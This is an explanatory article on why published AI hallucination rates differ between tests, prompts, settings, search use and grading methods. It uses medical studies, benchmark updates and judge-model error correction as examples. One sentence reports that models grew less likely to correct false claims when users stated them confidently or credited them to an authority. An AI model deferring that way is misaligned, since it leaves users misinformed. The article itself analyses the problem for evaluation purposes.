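Grok 4 Fast gave far more wrong answers than GPT-4.1 from memory, 70 per 100 against 45. On the search test it gave 12 to GPT-4.1's 32. Neither result is a better description of how much the two models hallucinate. A developer building a search assistant should look at the second, and someone who plans to run a model offline should look at the first. (The two tests use different questions, so the table doesn't show how much a search tool would reduce errors on the same question.)

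For images, Cheng and colleagues separate answers that leave out essential facts from answers that contradict known ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, 46.9%, because it covered more of the essential facts than most models. But 41% of its responses contained a contradiction. GPT-5 mini had the lowest contradiction rate, 35%, with an accuracy of 41.5%.

Among newer models, the leader varied by task. In March 2026 The Aggregate Digest reported that GPT-5.2 led the FACTS test on supplied documents with 76%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led on search with 86% and on memory with 79%.

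### Three ways to count errors in medicine

A rate for "health" would still combine very different tasks. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint by Bodanki and colleagues on how Epic IP Insights, a tool that summarizes patients' records, performed in a group of seven hospitals. The study counted individual claims, although the headline suggests that about one summary in eight contains an error.

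The researchers built an automated detector that splits each summary into single claims and checks them. It found 40,452 claims in 671 summaries and flagged 11.79% of the claims as hallucinations, or about seven of the roughly 60 claims in an average summary. Unless the hallucinations were concentrated in a few summaries, most summaries must have contained at least one, so the share of summaries with a hallucination would be much higher than 12%. The detector also adds uncertainty. Physicians checked it on a final sample of five summaries and disagreed with it on 3% of the claims, which isn't small compared with a rate of 12%.

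Other medical studies use different units. *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System* describes a model that rewrote heart-scan reports for patients. Reviewers found one hallucination in 60 reports, where the model wrongly inferred that a patient needed a pacemaker. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, clinicians had to correct errors in 40% of the cases that GPT-4o, now an old model, summarized from patients' charts. All three tools condense medical records, but their published figures of 12% of claims, 2% of reports and 40% of cases can't be ranked because the studies used different models, tasks, units and definitions of an error.

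A hallucination rate also doesn't measure what a summary omits. Epic's tool drew on average on only 5.8% of each patient's available notes, which could make its summaries badly incomplete even if every claim in them were true. In a pilot of AI-drafted hospital summaries that epocrates reported on, missing information was the most common problem (25%), followed by factual mistakes (20%), while made-up content was rare (2%). A tester who counted only made-up content would publish a rate of 2% and miss the tool's more common problems.

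### Harder questions, higher rates

Tasks can also vary in difficulty, as Vectara showed when it replaced the articles behind its summarization leaderboard in late 2025. The old set had 1,000 articles, and the best models had bunched together at the top. The new set has more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models process), on subjects including sports, medicine, law and finance.

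About half of the new articles are simple and half complex. Vectara's example of a simple article is a first-person news piece about panic attacks. Its complex example is a passage from a computer chip manual that explains how the voltages on 16 pins determine how the device starts up. Rates were higher for complex articles and tended to rise with length. The overall rate could therefore overstate how often a model would hallucinate for a newspaper and understate it for an electronics company.

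Rates on the new set were much higher than on the old one. Gemini 3 Pro, which had just come out, had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25, while the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Vectara attributes the rise to the longer and more challenging articles. That is probably right, but Vectara also changed the prompt slightly, which may account for some of the rise. A model's rate could therefore go up between the two leaderboards without the model becoming worse at summarizing.

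Test designers have good reason to make questions hard, because a test can't separate models that all get nearly everything right. For the FACTS memory test, Cheng and colleagues started with questions that reflect what many users want to know, but chose the least common topics among them. They then dropped every question that at least one of five open-weight models, which anyone can download, had answered correctly from memory. Gemini 3 Pro's 22 wrong answers per 100 were on the questions that remained.

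In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that search the web and write long reports. To choose 75 of their 100 tasks, they ran two open-source agents on a larger pool and kept the tasks that produced the most hallucinations. They created the other 25 by altering details in answerable questions to make them unanswerable. On this set, about 22% of the claims from each of the Google, OpenAI and Perplexity agents were unsupported or attributed to the wrong source. Zhan and colleagues call the set a stress test, and the 22% figure is not an estimate of the rate on ordinary research tasks.

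A test made up of hard questions can greatly overstate how often a user sees wrong answers. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of someone's questions are as hard as those on the test, and that a model gets 30% of these wrong but only 1% of the rest. Its error rate is 30% on the test, but 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 1% = 2.45% for the user. Doing this calculation for real users requires knowing what share of their questions is hard. That share may be higher than 5%, since people often ask a chatbot about things they couldn't easily find out themselves.

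Even open-ended factual tests that look similar can differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI ran seven models of the GPT-5 generation and earlier, without browsing, on three sets of prompts. All seven had their highest hallucination rate on FActScore, which asks for biographies, and their lowest on LongFact-Concepts. One model's rate was 5.9% on LongFact-Concepts and 24.2% on FActScore. Another's was 2.3% and 37.7%, so which of the two had the lower rate depended on the prompts.

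Filtering questions can also change how models rank. For the FACTS search test, Cheng and colleagues removed all questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, to make sure the test required search. Flash then finished last of 15 models. Its rivals may still have been able to answer some of the remaining questions without searching, which could explain part of the result.

### New questions under an old name

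Gemini 4 Argon had a published hallucination rate of 15% on *AA-Omniscience* in September 2026 and 4% in October. In between, Artificial Analysis updated the benchmark from version 1 to version 1.1. It removed the questions it had made public and the saturated questions (those that most models get right, so they no longer separate the models). It also added new questions and revised others that were ambiguous or had errors.

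Most models scored slightly lower on the new version, with a median drop of 0.6 points of net score. Artificial Analysis says this "reflects the dataset change, not model regression". Likewise, Argon's improvement from 15% to 4% isn't evidence that Google made the model more honest.

The published rate leaves out correct answers, so removing questions that Argon had answered correctly can't have caused the fall. This rules out the removal of most of the saturated questions. Removing the public questions should also have made little difference, because they were only a tenth of the old test and Artificial Analysis had selected them to give results like those of the full set. The remaining possible causes are the new and revised questions, or a change in the model or its settings that isn't apparent from the name "Gemini 4 Argon (high)".

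The revised questions may have mattered most for cautious models such as Argon, which gave about 7.5 wrong answers per 100 questions on version 1 and about two on version 1.1. If a model answers only when it is fairly sure, a large share of its few recorded errors could come from unclear questions or wrong reference answers. Correcting five such cases per 100 questions would remove two thirds of Argon's errors, but only about a quarter of the 19 or so that GPT-6 Astra made on version 1. This would fit with Argon's net score, which rose from 42 to 46 while the average fell, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm it.

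Comparing rates across the two versions can be misleading. On version 1, Astra's published rate was 3.4 times Argon's. Someone who took Astra's 51% from a September article and Argon's 4% from the current results page would conclude that Astra's rate was almost 13 times as high.

### Does the order hold when the levels change?

A single number could still help people choose between products if models ranked in the same order from test to test. Large models tend to know more than small ones about most things, which is some reason to expect a stable order. If one general ability underlies all the scores, any reasonable test should reveal it.

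Models rank in a fairly similar order on tests of the same kind. Artificial Analysis found a correlation of 0.991 between 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions of version 1.1, where 1 would mean that one score perfectly predicts the other. But Artificial Analysis chose the public questions so that the results would match, so the correlation shows only that a well-chosen sample can stand in for the whole test.

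In a fairer check, Deniz and colleagues compared 14 models' results on older, fixed hallucination tests with results on their new questions. The rates changed a lot, with GPT-5's falling from 16.1% to 7.1%, but the top four models and the bottom three kept their order. Of the 91 pairs of models, 79 kept their order, nine swapped and three were tied on one of the tests. All nine swaps were between models less than two percentage points apart on the new questions. When Deniz and colleagues generated another set of questions with the same method, about 87% of pairs kept their order, so some reshuffling happens even when the test's design stays the same.

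This agreement partly reflects the range of models. The 14 include GPT-5 and a model with only one billion parameters, which any test should separate. Buyers usually compare closely matched models, whose order was least stable. For instance, Grok 4 was almost ten points behind Gemma 4 31B on the older tests but 1.6 points ahead on the new questions.

Models often rank in a different order on different tasks. The FACTS results for 15 models allow a comparison of every pair of tasks. A rank correlation of 1 means that two tasks put the models in the same order, 0 means that the orders are unrelated, and −1 means that one order is the reverse of the other. The last column gives the share of the 105 pairs of models that kept their order from one task to the other, which would be about 50% by chance.

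| Tasks compared | Rank correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Images and search | −0.10 | 46% |
| Documents and search | 0.04 | 54% |
| Memory and search | 0.23 | 57% |
| Memory and documents | 0.28 | 59% |
| Images and documents | 0.54 | 70% |
| Images and memory | 0.54 | 71% |

With 15 models, two unrelated rankings would show a correlation of at least 0.52, positive or negative, about one time in twenty. The two highest figures are therefore weak evidence of a shared ability, and the other four are hardly evidence at all. Ranking the models by wrong answers per question instead of accuracy makes little difference, giving a correlation of about 0.32 between memory and search.

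These tests don't all seem to measure general ability either. When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience*, it compared the net scores with its index of overall intelligence. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the index but poorly on the knowledge test, because they gave so many wrong answers. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that ranked below the leaders on other tests, did well on the knowledge test.

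*AA-Omniscience* and HLE-Diamond allow a limited comparison of today's leading models. In results Artificial Analysis published in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort led both, with a net score of 48 on the first and an accuracy of 68% on the second. Below it, Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than GPT-6 Astra on version 1 of *AA-Omniscience* (67% to 63%) but less accurate on HLE-Diamond (60% to 64%). HLE-Diamond is half reasoning, which may favor Astra, and a four-point gap on 1,000 questions could be partly due to chance. HLE-Diamond's published scores also don't separate wrong answers from abstentions, so we can't tell from them whether the models' hallucination rates would follow the same order.

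## Which prompt and settings: how the rate moves for the same question

Two testers can put the same questions to the same model and publish different rates because one worded the questions differently, allowed the model more computation or turned on web search. Some of these changes barely move the average rate, while others halve it or change which model looks best. Even a tester who changes nothing will get some different answers on a second run.

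### Wording: steady averages, unsteady answers

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) studied how 16 models respond to small changes in the prompt on eight multiple-choice tests of factual knowledge. A person who knew the answers would choose the same ones despite these changes. Where they could, they kept the wording of the question the same. For Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, they put the answer options in 20 different orders. For TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions, they used 50 different orders of the six sample questions and answers that come before each real question. Wiki-FACTOR, whose items come from Wikipedia, had nothing to shuffle, so they used software to write ten paraphrases of each item.

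Llama2-13B-Chat got about 35% of the Med-HALT questions right, and that score hardly varied with the order of the options (standard deviation 0.42 percentage points). Yet reordering the options changed the model's answer at least once on about 60% of the questions. The study's text gives the standard deviation as 0.23, but its tables list that figure for another model.

Both results can be true because the changes cancel out. If a new prompt makes the canal model miss 50 questions it used to get right, and correctly answer 50 it used to miss, the model still has 600 correct answers.

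The table shows a few of the results. The last column is the share of questions on which the model's answer changed at least once.

| Model | Test | Accuracy | Standard deviation | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B-Chat | Med-HALT | 34.8% | 0.4 | 61% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | Med-HALT | 34.6% | 0.2 | 31% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | TruthfulQA | 39.3% | 0.8 | 17% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | TrueFalse | 92.8% | 0.8 | 13% |
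| Llama3-8B | FEVER | 57.2% | 11.9 | 44% |

The top two models are almost equally accurate on Med-HALT, but one changed its answers on twice as many questions as the other. A published accuracy or hallucination rate would not show this difference. On FEVER, where the model judges whether claims are true, average accuracy itself changed when Ganesh and colleagues varied the 16 worked examples in the prompt. A tester who used only one set of examples could easily have reported 46% or 68% accuracy for the same model.

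In the 60% figure, a question counts as changed if even one of its 20 versions gets a different answer from the rest. The chance that a single rewording changes the answer can be much lower. If a model gives its usual answer to a question 97% of the time, the chance that it departs from that answer at least once in 20 tries is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. For a user, a better measure is the probability that two randomly chosen versions of the question get the same answer. Ganesh and colleagues also calculate this, and treat a question as stable if the probability is at least 80%.

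Sorting the questions this way shows which answers a user could have relied on. On TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, accuracies were typically 25% to 30%, but the models were consistently right on only 15% to 20% of the questions. Their errors also differed between the two tests. On TruthfulQA most were consistent. Llama3-8B-Instruct kept answering that Rosa Parks was the first person in the US civil rights movement to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger, although Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. Med-HALT produced many more unstable answers. When the question was how many lobes it takes, at minimum, to form a permanent tooth, the same model's answer moved between 1, 2, 3 and 4. (The answer is 4.)

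Someone who asks one question can't tell from the average which kind of answer they got. Asking again in other words may expose an unstable answer but not a consistent mistake. On one Med-HALT question, about a pregnant woman who might have Lyme disease, two versions of Llama 3 made the same error. One switched between drugs when the options were reordered. The other chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, every time, so a user who checked by asking twice would have trusted it more.

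These models are old and fairly small, the newest from 2024. On Med-HALT they did not score far above guessing, and guesses change easily. More accurate models usually changed their answers less often. On TrueFalse, GPT-J-6B was right about half the time and changed its answer on every question, while Llama3-8B-Instruct was right 93% of the time and changed its answer on 13% of questions. Today's leading models would therefore probably change far fewer than 60% of their answers on these tests, though the share could be high again on questions hard enough to make them guess.

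### Instructions about length, tone and sources

The rate also depends on how users and companies tell a model to answer. In 2025 Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, reported that instructions to be brief made most of the models it tested on the Phare benchmark less reliable, and in the worst case cut their resistance to hallucination by 20%. Giskard's explanation is that correcting a mistake in a question takes space. For example, a model asked to explain in one sentence why Japan won the Second World War has little room to say that Japan lost.

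Models also became less likely to correct a false claim when users stated it with great confidence or credited it to an authority such as a teacher, by up to 15% compared with a neutral wording. The 20% and 15% are extremes from models that are now old, so they are a poor guide to the size of the effects today. But a company that adds "be concise" to its system prompt to save money should measure its rate again, because the published rate may no longer apply.

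Longer answers carry a different risk, because they contain more claims that could be wrong. The risk grows if the model also has to name its sources, as it does in *HalluHard*, a test by Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026). They wrote or collected 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. For all but the programming questions, the models had to cite sources in the text for their factual claims.

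A judge model then looked up each cited source. It counted a claim as a hallucination if the source did not exist as cited or did not fully support the claim. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but wrote that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", although the paper says the answers should not change over time. The grading is strict, and for legal cases a wrong year in the citation is enough to fail a claim.

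With search off, the models had to produce these citations from memory. GPT-5 without reasoning hallucinated in 92.8% of its claims about medical guidelines. A true claim fails in *HalluHard* if the model attributes it to the wrong guideline, so this figure doesn't mean that 93% of what GPT-5 says about medicine is false. Many of the same claims might have passed a test that checked only whether they were true.

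### Reasoning effort

Fan and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of two models on their legal questions and measured the share of claims that were hallucinations.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2 | Claude 4.5 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | not reported |
| Low | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| Medium | 33.5% | 44.7% |
| High | 25.7% | 44.8% |

Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 hallucinated at about the same rate as Claude. At high effort, its rate was little more than half of Claude's. Most of that drop came from turning reasoning on, and the rate then rose from low to medium effort before falling again. Claude's rate barely changed with the setting.

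Higher effort did increase the number of errors, because Claude wrote fuller answers and the judge found more claims to check. Fan and colleagues checked at most five claims in each of 300 responses, for a total of 1,184 at low effort and 1,454 at high effort. At the rates in the table, about 547 of these were hallucinations at low effort and 651 at high effort. A reader of the longer answers would therefore meet about a fifth more false or badly sourced claims, even though the rate was slightly lower.

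Reasoning usually helped in the other subjects too, but there were exceptions. GPT-5.2's rate on medical guidelines rose from 72.7% to 74.0% with reasoning on, and the reasoning version of DeepSeek's model had a slightly higher overall rate than the ordinary one, 76.8% against 75.8%. *HalluWorld* shows a similar pattern for newer models. On its 12 hardest combinations of task and format in a simulated grid, extended thinking lowered the average rate of Claude Opus 4.6 from 19.5% to 17.8%. The rate fell on seven of the 12, rose on three and stayed the same on two.

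More effort can also make a rate much worse. Gemini 4 Carbon's published rate on *AA-Omniscience* was 4% at medium effort, the same as Gemini 4 Argon's, and 11% at high effort. Its wrong answers also rose, from probably fewer than two per 100 questions to four or five, so a change in the denominator alone doesn't explain the increase. High effort may still have been the better setting, because it may have produced many more right answers.

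One possible reason is that reasoning changes how often a model declines to answer. *AbstentionBench* found that extra training in reasoning made models worse at abstaining. Fan and colleagues found that the effect depends on the model. On a separate set of short questions, many about little-known artworks and papers, GPT-5.2 declined considerably more often with reasoning on, while DeepSeek's models tended to decline less often. A publisher therefore can't adjust a rate for a difference in effort by a standard amount, and has to rerun the test at the setting people use.

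### Web search

Search had a larger effect than reasoning in *HalluHard*. The table gives the hallucination rates of the two models that Fan and colleagues ran both with and without search. The programming rates are based on responses with at least one error, while the rates for other subjects are based on individual claims, so the average combines two units.

| Configuration | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
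|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, search off | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, search on | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus, search off | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus, search on | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved Claude's average rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. GPT-5.2's average was about six points lower than Claude's without search but eight points higher with it. With search, GPT-5.2's rate rose slightly in law and Claude's rose slightly in programming, but both increases are small enough to be due to chance.

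Most of the errors that remained with search on were claims that the cited source did not support. On the research questions, the share of Claude's claims with a false or faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% with search, and GPT-5.2's fell from 28.1% to 6.4%. But 29.5% of Claude's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's still failed the check that the source supported the claim. Many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found, so they could find the right paper and still have to guess at its details.

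Fan and colleagues also noticed that Claude cited many more encyclopedias, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers. They think this probably explains the gap. If so, Claude's lead comes partly from choosing sources that are easier to read, which might satisfy a student but not a scientist who needs the original papers.

On short factual questions, search can remove nearly all the errors. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with reasoning and search got 95.1% of SimpleQA right, which is close to the maximum because about 3% of the test's own answers are thought to be wrong. Search also seems to help with longer answers on well-documented subjects. When OpenAI ran five models with browsing on three sets of prompts, no model had a rate above 5.7% on any set. Without browsing, one model reached 37.7% on the biographies, one of the same three sets. The chart without browsing covers seven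 models, so the two figures may come from different models.

Search can also make individual answers less consistent. Ganesh and colleagues gave their models Wikipedia passages found by a simple search program, and the models made fewer errors overall. But paraphrasing a question could lead the program to a different passage. In one item, Llama3-8B-Instruct usually chose an answer that said a bar owner named Tarracino had retired in 1992. He retired in 1989, and the model chose the correct answer only when the wording brought up the right document. The probability that two wordings would get the same answer fell from 82% to 45%. Modern search tools are much better, but their results also depend on the query. The web also changes from day to day, so a rate measured with search on needs a date.

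### Later in the conversation

Many hallucination tests put each question in a new conversation, although people often ask follow-up questions. In *HalluHard*, another language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, each based on the conversation so far, so the model under test replies three times. The published rates are averages over the three replies.

On law, research and medicine, hallucinations became more common in later replies. Fan and colleagues argue that the models build on their own earlier mistakes, because they see the whole conversation each time they reply. They found that GPT-5.2 without reasoning later repeated 34 of the 166 incorrect references (20%) from its first replies to research questions. Claude 4.5 Opus repeated 10 of 256 (4%).

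This may be only part of the explanation. The later questions differ from the first ones, and the simulated user's instructions for the legal conversations were to be "specific and focused on legal precedents, cases, or principles". Specific questions are usually harder to answer from memory. To separate the two effects, a tester would have to ask the same question at the start of some conversations and at the end of others.

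In programming conversations, the rate fell in later replies. Fan and colleagues found that these conversations tended to start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function, which left less room for invented code. A rate for first replies could therefore be too high or too low for a long conversation, depending on how the conversation develops.

### Asking again

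A model can also give different answers to an identical prompt, because most chatbots choose each fragment of text partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Fan and colleagues tried three temperatures on GLM-4.7, and its average rates were 77.1%, 77.2% and 77.5%. Claude 4.5 Opus's rate was 60.0% at the lowest setting and 59.6% at the highest. Temperature therefore seems to have little effect on the average rate. As with the changes of wording, though, individual answers may have changed even where the average stayed steady.

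Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this consistency directly in recent models. The benchmark, from Google DeepMind, has 544 prompts in families of four closely related versions. Most people find the tasks easy. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

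The five best of the 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries and succeeded at least once in every family. When Kelly and colleagues counted a family as a success only if the model was right every time, across repeated runs and related versions, the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

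A drop of this size can occur without any special weakness in the model. If a model is right on 97% of tries and each try is independent, it will be right four times in a row 0.97⁴, or 88.5%, of the time, and ten times in a row about 74% of the time. The 97% is a reasonable guide for someone asking a single question, but a company whose process needs ten correct answers in a row should expect that process to fail about one time in four.

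*Humanity's First Exam* tests elementary tasks such as counting, arithmetic and following instructions rather than recall of facts, so it doesn't measure hallucination in the usual sense. Of the wrong answers, 73% were on visual perception. Kelly and colleagues also chose starting prompts that at least one of five recent models had failed at least once in four tries, so the models would probably be more reliable on easy tasks not chosen this way. The 85.8% therefore can't replace the missing repeat of Ganesh and colleagues' study on current models. It does show that the best models of late 2026 still get some simple tasks right on one try and wrong on another.

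### What to state and what to give as a range

The publisher of a rate chooses the reasoning effort, the system prompt, the temperature and whether search is on, and can account for all of these by stating the settings it used. If customers can change a setting, the publisher should give a separate rate for each common choice. An average of Carbon's 4% and 11% would describe neither setting. The publisher also has to give the date if search was on, and the number of replies it graded if it tested conversations.

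Users decide how to word a question and how a conversation develops, and no publisher can list every way of asking. Repeated runs of the same prompt also differ by chance. A publisher should therefore report a range, found by running the test several times with different wordings.

A publisher who gives a range of averages should also say how many questions the model got wrong every time and how many it got wrong only sometimes. Llama2-13B-Chat's range on Med-HALT would have been very narrow, and a reader given only that range would have thought the model was consistent.

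Suppose the tester in the canal example asks the 1,000 questions in ten rounds, wording each question differently every time. The rate per question is between 14% and 16% in every round and averages 15%. The model gets 90 questions wrong in all ten rounds and another 200 wrong in three rounds out of ten, on average. Those 200 questions add an average of 60 errors per round, which with the other 90 makes 150. A user who asks again may catch an error on the 200 questions, but on the other 90 the model will be wrong again, and if it also gives the same wrong answer each time, only an outside source will reveal the mistake. The tester also has to publish the number of rounds, because with 20 rounds, more questions would have gone wrong at least once.

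## Who grades, and how uncertain the result is

The 15% in the canal example depends on two assumptions, that every answer is either right or wrong and that the grader never makes a mistake. Neither assumption holds for most tests of longer writing. A long answer usually mixes true and false claims, and a judge model's false alarms can outnumber the real hallucinations. Even with a perfect grader, the result would be somewhat uncertain, because a test contains only a sample of the questions people could ask.

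### Whole answers or single claims

A tester can report the share of claims that are false or the share of answers that contain at least one false claim. If each claim has a probability p of being false, and the errors are independent, an answer with k claims contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an answer makes 20 claims, each with an independent 1% chance of being false, the chance that it contains at least one false claim is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A company could truthfully publish either 1% or 18% as the hallucination rate for the same answers.

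Counting errors per claim or per answer can also change which model looks best. Suppose model A makes 5 claims per answer and gets 2% of them wrong, while model B makes 20 and gets 1% wrong. B has the lower rate per claim, but 18% of its answers contain an error, compared with about 10% of A's. Someone who only needs a short reply might prefer A, but getting all 20 facts from A would take four questions and produce twice as many errors as B.

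Real errors are rarely independent, because one false claim tends to lead to others. When errors cluster, fewer answers contain one. If each answer has 20 claims and 1% of all claims are false, the share of answers with an error can range from 1% (when every claim in the bad answers is false) to 20% (when no answer has more than one error). The formula is a rough guide, so a publisher that has counted errors both per claim and per answer should print both rates.

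The size of an improvement also depends on whether errors are measured per claim or per response. According to the AI news site Aigazine, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 Thinking gave an error rate of 0.8% of claims, down almost half from 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. The share of responses with at least one major error fell by about a third, from 8.8% to 5.8%.

### Splitting a long answer into claims

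The usual way to grade long answers comes from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). They asked three chatbots for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. Annotators split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and other annotators checked every fact against Wikipedia. A biography's score is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports. A model's score is the average across its biographies, excluding any it declined to write.

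Whole sentences would have been too coarse a unit to grade, because a ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

ChatGPT scored 58%, so 42% of its facts failed. Perplexity, which searched the web, had a failure rate of 28.5%. The score counts facts that annotators labelled irrelevant to the person as failures, and these made up more than half of Perplexity's failures. Without the irrelevant facts, the failure rate drops to about 15% for Perplexity and 35% for ChatGPT.

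Annotators can also mark a fact as unsupported when it isn't false. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's facts that had been marked unsupported. Annotators had judged seven of them against the whole page, often marking them unsupported because Wikipedia didn't mention something it would be expected to mention. Another three were annotator mistakes.

Grading by hand cost about $4 per biography, so testers now use language models for both steps. In one current method, VeriScore, a model extracts only the claims that somebody could verify and checks each against ten web search results. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, used it to compare versions of a small Llama model and found that the results depended heavily on the details:

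- Two runs of the extraction step produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the responses.
- Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of the web lowered the share of supported claims by about 20 points for the models that wrote at length. It also changed their ranking.
- One version of the model gave mostly one-word answers, which contain no claims to check. It scored 10% when those answers counted as zero and 78% when they were left out.

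Two of the researchers then labelled 300 claims themselves, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct but only 65% of its rejections were, so about a third of the errors it reported were not errors. VeriScore had rejected about 57% of the claims in the original Llama model's biographies. If the same proportions apply there, the true error rate is nearer 38%.

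### What judge errors do to a rate

Two numbers describe how well a judge detects hallucinations. Sensitivity is the share of real hallucinations that it flags. Specificity is the share of sound answers that it correctly passes. Together they determine the rate a tester will see:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a model hallucinates in 2% of 10,000 answers, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Of the 200 hallucinations, the judge flags 180. It also flags 5% of the 9,800 sound answers, which is 490. The tester reports a rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and 73% of the 670 flags are false alarms.

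| True rate | Observed rate | Share of flags that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 85% |
| 2% | 6.7% | 73% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 33% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 10% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 5% |

With this judge, even a model that never hallucinated would get a rate of about 5%. If a developer cut its model's true rate in half, from 2% to 1%, the published rate would fall by only an eighth. When the true rate is above one third, the published rate is too low, because the judge misses more hallucinations than it flags by mistake. Judge error therefore matters most for the best models, whose true rates are low.

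### Recovering the true rate

A tester who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can turn the formula around:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85, or 2%. The correction comes from a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect diagnostic test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They estimate the judge's error rates from a calibration set, a batch of answers that both people and the judge have graded, and give an interval that accounts for the batch's size.

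The interval can be very wide when hallucinations are rare. Suppose the calibration set has 100 hallucinations and 100 sound answers, and the judge correctly labels 90 of the hallucinations and 95 of the sound answers. The simplest version of Lee and colleagues' interval is then 2% plus or minus 5 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 7%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the five sound answers that the judge wrongly flagged. If it had flagged three or seven instead, the corrected rate would have changed by more than two points.

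If people instead graded 200 randomly chosen answers without a judge, a 2% rate would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. Lee and colleagues show that, for the same number of human labels, a corrected judge beats human grading only if the judge is accurate enough, and that its advantage is greatest when the true rate is near 50%. None of the seven judges they examined on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough. When errors are rare, it is probably better for people to recheck every answer the judge flagged and a random sample of those it passed. In the example, that would remove the 490 false alarms and leave only the 20 missed hallucinations to estimate.

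Comparing two models adds another problem, because a judge may grade one more accurately than the other. Suppose two models both hallucinate in 2% of answers, but the second writes in a plainer style, and the judge's specificity is 95% on the first model's answers and 97% on the second's. The observed rates will be 6.7% for the first model and 4.7% for the second. If the tester uses the first model's specificity to correct both rates, the second model's corrected rate is −0.3%, which is impossible.

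Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences of this kind on real questions. Each judge's score was its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.53 when it graded Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 when it graded Gemma 3 12B. On mathematics questions, the scores were almost equal, at 0.67 and 0.64. In one biology comparison, using the same calibration for both models ranked the less accurate one higher with high confidence. Fiedler therefore recommends calibrating the judge on each model separately before trusting a shared correction.

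### How closely judges match people

Recent AI judges agree well with people on short factual answers. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), three graduate annotators and GPT-5.6 Sol graded the same answers from four leading models. The annotators agreed with the AI judge on 90% to 93% of the answers. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance and is 1 when two graders always agree, was between 0.82 and 0.88. The judge ranked the four models in the same order as the annotators did.

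The graders disagreed on 7% to 10% of individual answers, but their shares of fully correct answers differed by only 1.4 points on average. Most of the disagreements canceled out because right and wrong answers were both common and the judge graded too high about as often as too low. At a true hallucination rate of 2%, there would be too few missed hallucinations to offset the false alarms. Overall, the judge still scored all four models slightly too high. The error was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge itself, at 2.0 points, but the gap is too small to show that it favored its own answers.

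Agreement between model judges and people falls as the grading gets subtler. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), a Gemini judge matched people on all 200 answers when it only had to distinguish hallucinations from refusals. In two other settings, including one about how plausible an answer was, agreement was between 83% and 87%. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found a median kappa of 0.78 across ten studies. In one case it describes, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 on ordinary medical concepts and 0.24 on concepts the researchers had altered.

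*Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), a paper on mental health chatbots, found that GPT judges caught only 9.3% of the hallucinations. If those judges raised no false alarms, a true hallucination rate of 20% would appear as less than 2%.

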